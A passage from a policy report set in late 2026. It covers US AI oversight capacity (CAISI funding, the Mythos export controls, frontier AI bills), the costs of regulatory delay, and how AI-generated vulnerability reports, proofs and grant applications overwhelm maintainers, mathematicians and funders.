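CAISI's funding is also insecure. About two-thirds comes from its 2026 appropriation and the rest from a loan, according to the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' recommendations. The institute proposes a CAISI with 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. To reach these figures, it listed the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, and estimated how many staff each job needs. The two largest items are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests.

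The total of $84 million starts with 184 employees. Each costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 plus the usual additional costs, so together they cost $64 million. Overheads add 10%, bringing that to $71 million. Outside contracts then add 10% of the $71 million and computing power adds 8%, which gives the $84 million. At the same total cost per person, CAISI's present budget pays for about 33 people, and the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027 would pay for about 59. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

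The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that the UK devotes to its institute. That looks too high, because American federal spending is only about four times British public spending, which scales the UK institute's £66 million up to roughly $350 million. Even so, the UK is spending much more for its size than the US.

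The $84 million estimate is probably too low. It assumes that most tests, once built, will last for many years, so that their builders can move on to other work. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since it has already had to make a harder set of tasks. The allowance for computing power is also small, at about $120 per employee per working day, a twentieth of what the median OpenAI researcher used in October. Developers could give CAISI free access, as Anthropic did for METR, but CAISI would then depend on the companies it was testing.

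Fist and colleagues treat the $84 million as a minimum and think CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size. They want it to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and the ability to place staff in the labs. CAISI has little independence now. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and mission by announcement (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Congress could prevent another such change by writing CAISI into law. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed doing so, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

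More funding for CAISI has support in both parties. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The House draft would have authorised $100 million a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. But an authorisation only permits the funding, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

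Staff numbers would matter even more if the law required a test before every release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. CAISI has about 33 people, and several labs release models every few months, so it would have to delay some releases or test them superficially.

### June 2026

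In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for sharing the most capable models with the government before release. One clause ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

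Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is the publicly accessible version of Mythos (Brennan Center, 2026). *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the directive halted foreign use of the models. Americans lost access too, possibly because an online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

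For two weeks, nobody outside government knew whether this was a new policy or special treatment for Anthropic. The handling of GPT-5.6 showed that it was a new policy, as Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released that model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government had vetted them. OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

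The US government can take a frontier model off the market without a new law, ten days after disclaiming any licensing scheme. It was able to act that quickly because of export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Most decisions under that law are exempt from the usual public consultation and court review, so officials can act quickly but rarely have to explain their decisions.

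The government was also less prepared than the ten days suggest. Officials had known since April that a Mythos model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They could have spent the next two months writing down what a developer must show before release.

### The cost in legal clarity

According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The administration got much the same result anyway. OpenAI had good reason to agree when the government asked for a limited launch, because a rival had just lost its two best products. Since OpenAI agreed, there was no order to challenge in court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day as the limited launch, described the programme as involuntary approval in practice.

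The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question could matter a great deal to the UK's institute, which has no power to demand early access.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the export controls were more about that feud than about the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that the same power could be used to give one political party early access to a new model before an election. Conner wrote both its article and the list of open questions,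 so they are not independent assessments. The James Madison Institute argues that if a company can't sell a model without the White House's approval, officials can demand almost anything in return.

Developers can't plan around rules they haven't seen, and they can't tell what to fix before releasing a similar model. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" that created major uncertainty. By the end of June, some in the industry were wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

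The June measures also mostly missed the source of the acceleration, because they did not limit internal deployment.

The White House is still making policy at this speed. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

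The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the draft into a bill and introduce it, which is fast for Congress. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) dates the introduction to 23 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

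By early December, two more proposals had followed it. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government safety standards |
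| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator could impose them |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | One |

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models even before labs used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. They would also face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

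The proposals disagree on who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers because AI moves faster than any law, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But somebody would have to build that market from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since it would have to cover only about five frontier labs. That seems right, provided that Congress pays for the testers, because giving the SAFE AI Act's duties to 33 people would achieve little.

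The timetable is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have this power without the standards or embedded evaluators meant to guide its use. The result could look much like June 2026, though with a clearer legal basis.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, proposals from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Even if the new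 Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of the act would not take effect until July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU AI Act has already been through most of this wait. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
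| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |

Most of the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

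The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that apply to frontier labs. The Commission can now enforce those rules, so the European AI Office is the only one of the three main AI bodies that can legally require a lab to hand over information about a model. It has had that power for only four months, so it is too early to tell how well the office will use it.

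### What an 18-month wait costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the technology is moving. If time horizons double every *D* months, then over a delay of *L* months they grow by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month delay covers five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. At the older METR estimate of about seven months, which Fist and colleagues used, the increase is about sixfold.

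| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 35 times | 8 times |

A 32-fold rise would take the best public models from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the doubling time were seven months, they would reach about four weeks.

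This calculation assumes that the trend holds, which is not certain, and the three-year figure in the fastest column is a reason to be cautious about extending it far. A model that can work 32 times as long is also not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. The danger might barely change if the new abilities are in harmless areas or if defences improve too. It could also jump when a model becomes able to do one critical thing, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen.

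Still, the table shows that on a fast trend, cutting the delay from 18 months to six would reduce the growth during it from 32-fold to about threefold. Lawmakers could shorten the delay for some measures but not others. A duty to let inspectors in needs little preparation, while a detailed safety standard takes time to write.

Rules that contain a fixed number can also become obsolete as AI improves, while a rule that gives officials access to a lab works the same way whatever the lab's models can do. Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer needs only about a fifth as much computation to reach the same ability after 18 months. A model as capable as the ones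 that worried lawmakers could then fall below the threshold. It is sensible to let regulators update such numbers without a new act, as the Commission can in the EU.

### The case for slow law

Slow lawmaking also has advantages. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Commission wrote its first draft of the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the EU later scrambled to add rules for generative models. If the EU had rushed the draft through in 2022, the law would have contained few rules for the most important kind of AI. Nobody knows which assumption in today's bills will be just as outdated in 2028.

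Rushed rulemaking also favours those who already have access to officials. When governments skip public consultation to save time, smaller companies and critics lose a chance to object before a rule is settled. Officials then tend to rely on the few labs that understand the technology, and those labs may favour rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Governments can also abuse new powers. Fist and colleagues therefore require that their proposals avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

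A hasty rule may not save time, because if a court strikes it down after two years, the agency has to start again. This is a serious risk in the United States, where, since 2024, courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download.

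Defenders of slow law can also point out that governments can act in the meantime. The Commerce Department has its export controls, and the Commission has its enforcement powers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, partly because it mainly requires disclosure. Its effects will depend on how officials apply it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that those choices will matter well beyond California.

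Courts can act under laws that are older than AI. Someone harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence, and a judge can issue an emergency order within days if the case is strong enough. The prospect of large damages may also make developers more careful long before any trial. But a lawsuit usually requires an injured person who knows what happened, and a full trial can take years. The plaintiff may also struggle to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, because there are few settled standards. Courts are therefore a better remedy for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice than for research moving too fast inside a lab.

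These are good reasons to pass permanent rules slowly, but weaker reasons to oppose a temporary emergency power, because the June episode shows that a government in a hurry will improvise one anyway. It would be better for Congress to define that power in advance. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A short expiry date would limit the damage from a mistaken order. Requiring officials to publish new evidence before renewing the order would also make it harder to use as a standing threat.

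Neither side's argument is a reason to delay hiring testers, who take time to recruit and train and would be useful under any of the three proposals or none. The administration could start without Congress. The Institute for Progress notes that CAISI's parent agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Closing the gap between $15 million and $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. Other research at the agency would lose that funding, and Congress might later prefer to charge developers fees, as it does with drug companies. But the transfer could start this budget year, while most of the SAFE AI Act could not start before mid-2028.

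## What happens when findings arrive faster than they can be checked or used?

When people have to check findings one at a time, a surge leaves a backlog, and software security already has a large one. Mathematicians have coped better because computers can check many of the new proofs. Medicine has had no comparable surge because a new drug still needs years of trials in patients.

### Twice as many software flaws

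Security flaws in widely used software usually get an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. There were about 48,000 in all of 2025. Monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* rose from 3,009 in November 2025 to 5,649 in April 2026 and 17,223 in November 2026.

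Forecasters expected far fewer. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 59,427 for the year, with a 90% range of about 30,000 to 118,000, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). It later raised its central forecast to roughly 66,000. At November's rate, the total will pass the top of the February range before Christmas.

AI is probably the main cause of the surge in reported flaws. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, though APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions changes in how organisations report flaws. Many people are searching. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models, accounts for only about 0.5% of this year's entries, so Anthropic could do little to reduce the total by holding back its own reports.

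### From report to patch

The free program curl moves data over the internet and has billions of users, most of them indirect. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained how the project handles a suspected flaw. A researcher reports the flaw privately. The security team tries to reproduce it and decides whether it is a real security problem, which can occupy several people for days. The team rejects most reports at this stage. For the rest, the team and the researcher agree on how serious the flaw is and work out a fix. The project then publishes a warning and a corrected version, which users still have to install.

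In September 2025, seven people handled the three or four reports curl received each week. In October 2026, curl received about ten a day for a stretch (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 24 October), roughly 20 times the earlier rate. The release earlier that month fixed 24 vulnerabilities and came out after six weeks instead of the usual eight. Correcting older versions took another 55 patches (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 16 October).

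On 26 October, the project began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers of the code were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster". Attackers can read the public reports too, but more than 90% of past reports were below high severity. The project also limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time.

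In early November, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the AI's 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but many were problems that no user had ever run into. The AI was good at finding mistakes in the code but a poor judge of which ones mattered. One report was completely wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The reports were also far too long. By 18 November, the team still had 11 bugs left to fix.

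The security company Aisle also searched curl with AI, and Stenberg has only praise for the results. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Aisle's engineers found 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year and wrote several dozen changes to curl's code themselves. Skilled people at Aisle vouched for the findings, so curl's volunteers had less work on each one.

### Anthropic's backlog

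Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its own search for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic gives these figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of findings drops most at the first human check, where six outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws. Anthropic is also holding back many confirmed bugs because nobody has had time to report them.

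In October, Anthropic started a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which is how curl got its 45 reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up. Reports now reach maintainers sooner, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic could not do.

Critics have focused on the last stage. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The table's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

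Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws and marked 15 more as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Many of the reports are recent, and a fix takes time to write, so the share fixed should rise. But a backlog of this kind wastes some work as well as delaying it. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period, and VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first.

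### The national database

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, runs the US National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts add details to CVE entries, such as which products a flaw affects and how severe it is, so that other organisations can use software to identify what they need to fix.

The database fell behind before the AI surge. In early 2024, NIST cut back its analysis sharply and a large backlog formed. A year later the analysts were back to their old pace, but submissions had grown by 32% in 2024, so the backlog kept growing. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that the government uses or considers critical.

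NIST made that choice when about 5,600 entries were arriving each month, a third as many as in November. Software makers and others can supply severity scores themselves, and they usually do. In Epoch AI's data, about 9% of November's entries had no score, compared with 6% in 2025. About 1,500 entries had no score in November, six times the monthly average for 2025.

Setting priorities makes sense because attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the share at about 1.4%. For flaws found with AI, it was 1.3% in the first half of the year (14 of 1,061). But if the share holds steady while the number of flaws grows, attacks will still increase, and nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

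Attackers are also getting faster. For the flaws they used, the median time from publication to first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A patch helps attackers because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Anyone who installs the patch late is therefore more exposed than before it came out. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI for these comparisons.

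### When the fix causes the outage

Large software companies can produce patches quickly, but their customers then have to install them all. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

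Each patch changes software that other systems depend on, so a careful organisation first tries it on a few machines, checks that nothing has broken, and schedules a restart for a quiet hour. More patches and shorter deadlines leave less time for these steps. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 1% in a month with 100 fixes and about 13% in a month with 1,400.

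In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that officials and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

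Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends installing patches automatically wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, because delay is now the main danger. That is reasonable for an office laptop, but a hospital has to be more careful with the system that controls its drug pumps. A June directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets federal agencies' patching deadlines by risk. Agencies must assess whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for a break-in. This lets agencies use their limited testing time on the many patches that can wait.

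### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form a computer could check, which took until 2014.

AI now produces proofs that a computer can check from the start. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step against a small set of logical rules, so readers can know the conclusion holds without trusting the AI or following the argument. OpenAI included a Lean proof when it released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could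 work on improving the result without first spending months finding out whether it was true.

On the same day, 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result covers half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the other half was still open in late November. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

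A computer-checked proof can still need review by a committee. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but not that those definitions capture what physicists mean by the theory. A subtly wrong definition could make a hard problem easy. Lean also doesn't check who deserves credit. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the committee reviewing the proof found OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

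Five experts could check one famous proof in about a month, but they could not do the same for a thousand, so mathematicians will have to decide which results deserve that much attention. Delays in checking proofs at least put nobody in danger, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, already waits at least two years after publication before considering a solution.

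### Rentosertib's ten years

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is the large final test of whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

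Insilico took about 18 months to find a biological target and a candidate drug, which it announced in early 2021. Animal studies, smaller human trials and preparation for Phase 3 took the next five and a half years. The remaining steps are expected to take another three to four years, for a total of ten or eleven. If AI had found the drug instantly, patients would get it about a year and a half sooner.

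AI does not shorten the central part of a trial, which is waiting to see how patients fare. Lungs scar slowly, so trials in this disease usually follow each patient for about a year. Some harms appear only after months of treatment, or in only one patient in a thousand. AI can help with other trial work, such as finding suitable patients and drafting the application. It might also help choose better drugs to test, which could save more time than faster paperwork because most drugs that enter human trials fail.

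If AI produces many more drug candidates, the first shortage may be of patients for trials, especially in rare diseases. Drug regulators would have years of warning before companies applied for approval, because companies need permission to start human trials.

### Can AI do the checking?

Computer-checked proofs also work for software, and they can cover every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel.

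In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), one of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

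A proof of this kind could make some reports unnecessary as well as speed up the checking of others. Most of the flaws for which Anthropic lists public CVE records are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. If a proof rules out memory errors in a library, nobody has to find, report, rate and patch them one by one. But a proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it states. The RISC-V result doesn't cover larger inputs, for example, and a program without memory errors can still let a stranger log in as an administrator. People have to decide which properties are worth proving and read the statement carefully, much as the Yang–Mills committee had to.

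AI is much worse at judging which work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agreed with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and the chance is higher that at least one of several models would do so by luck, so the result is weak evidence of any skill.

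Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that in a November rerun, two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is small, and even human experts disagree fairly often about which proposal is better. Still, AI improved enormously at mathematics during these months but showed no sign of a similar gain in judging proposals, where it may take years to learn whether an idea was good.

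The curl reports show the same weakness on a smaller scale. A computer can run a test case and confirm that a program crashes, but deciding whether the crash matters requires knowing how people use the program and what an attacker could gain. According to one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

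### Which findings overload institutions?

An institution is most at risk when findings are easy to send, take human judgement to assess, and are dangerous to ignore, as reports of software flaws are. One of the flaws that the curl project fixed in October could, with enough bad luck, have let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, so maintainers can't discard a report just because it looks like the others.

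Drug applications also need expert judgement, but they are expensive to submit. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, and the money helps pay for reviewers, so its capacity can grow with the number of applications. The maintainers of curl receive no fee with each report. Patent offices do charge fees, but AI has made applications much cheaper to write, and an examiner still has to judge whether each invention is new. Patent offices therefore seem more likely than drug regulators to face a flood like curl's.

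Senders can also do more of the checking before they submit a finding. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. An office that receives too many findings could require a working test case, a proposed fix or a machine-checkable proof with each one. This would exclude some people who have found a real flaw but lack the skill to fix it, so the office should accept reports of the most serious flaws without any of these.

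## Can research funders still choose well, and what should they pay for?

Funders can still pick out weak proposals, but they have never been good at ranking the strong ones, and applicants using AI are now sending them many more that look strong. Funders can handle the extra proposals if they limit applications, require applicants to help review, and choose by lottery among proposals they cannot rank. They also need to rethink what they pay for, because one researcher's use of AI can now cost more than a whole academic team, and AI can suggest more experiments than laboratories can run.

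### Applications up by more than half

Applications to 12 research funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research is funded and run. Most of the rise came in 2025, when applications grew by about a third. Between 2022 and 2025, growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

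Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, published the figures in *Nature* in April 2026. They think AI has played a significant part, because the rise began soon after ChatGPT appeared, but they caution that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI affected the numbers, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Researchers everywhere got ChatGPT at the same time, so if one programme grew ten times as much as another, AI was probably not the only cause. Another cause is tighter finances. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that there are fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win the ones that remain.

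Applications for the European Research Council's (ERC) Starting Grants, which let early-career researchers build their own teams, have risen even more sharply. EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* gives the outcome of the 2026 call, and Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) gives the figures for 2027. The 2025 numbers are calculated from the growth rate in ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025).

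| Call | Applications | Grants | Applications per grant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 3,930 | About 480 | 8 | 12.2% |
| 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 11 | 8.8% |
| 2027 | 7,710 | Up to 373 | 21 | About 4.8% |

The ERC also widened its eligibility rules for 2027. Researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after their PhD, and now they are eligible for the first ten years. That doubles the number of PhD years that can apply, so the new rule alone would have doubled applications if graduates from every year applied at the same rate. Applications actually rose by 60%, but they had already grown by 22% the year before, under the old rule. Another 22% rise would have brought the total to about 5,900, roughly 1,800 short of the actual 7,710. The wider window and any other factors would account for that difference. The ERC knows when each applicant finished their PhD,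 so it could estimate the effect of the rule change much better by counting how many would have been eligible under the old rule.

Whatever the cause, work has shifted from applicants to reviewers. If AI cut the time needed to write a proposal from four weeks to one, applicants as a group would have spent 60% less time writing for the 2027 call than for the 2026 call, while reviewers had 60% more to read.

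### When every proposal reads well

The first of three problems that Rees and Wilsdon describe is the volume of applications. Today's chatbots help people polish an application, but an AI agent can study a researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and past winners, then write and submit the application itself. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees said, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

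The second problem is quality compression. AI improves weak proposals more than strong ones, so the scores bunch together near the top. The preprint *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 5% of Marie Curie fellowship proposals now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. Reviewers may also have become more generous, which would produce the same pattern.

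Compression is expensive because reviewers disagree so much. A funder deals with disagreement by averaging several reviews, so that individual errors partly cancel out. How well the average separates good proposals from less good ones depends on

*k* × (*q*/*e*)²,

where *k* is the number of reviewers per proposal, *q* is how widely the proposals differ in quality, and *e* is how widely reviewers' errors vary. If *q* halves, the funder needs four times as many reviewers per proposal to choose as reliably as before. With 60% more proposals as well, it needs 6.4 times as many reviews. No funder can find that many, so its choices will become more random.

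Difficulty telling proposals apart matters less if AI has made the weaker projects better planned, because choosing among projects at random then wastes less money than it used to. If AI has improved only the writing, the projects differ in quality as much as ever, but the differences are harder to see, so funders will back more bad ones.

The third problem is convergence. If AI agents write proposals, other agents help review them, and all of them have learned from the same past work, the process may favor the proposals that most resemble earlier winners.

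### Closer to last year's winners

The best evidence on convergence comes from the United States. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 131,000 public awards and about 5,700 confidential proposals, including failed ones, from two large universities. The proposals went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Their paper, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August.

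To estimate how much AI had contributed to an abstract, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and noted which words became more or less common. They then looked for the same shift in later abstracts. AI use rose sharply from 2023, but unevenly. One large group of abstracts showed almost none, while another showed AI changes in roughly 10% to 15% of sentences.

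They also measured how far each project was from everything the same agency had funded the year before, using software that places texts with similar content close together. Most importantly, they compared proposals by the same researcher, so a link between heavy AI use and less original proposals can't be explained by less original researchers using AI more. The table gives the differences between low and high AI use (the 25th and 75th percentiles).

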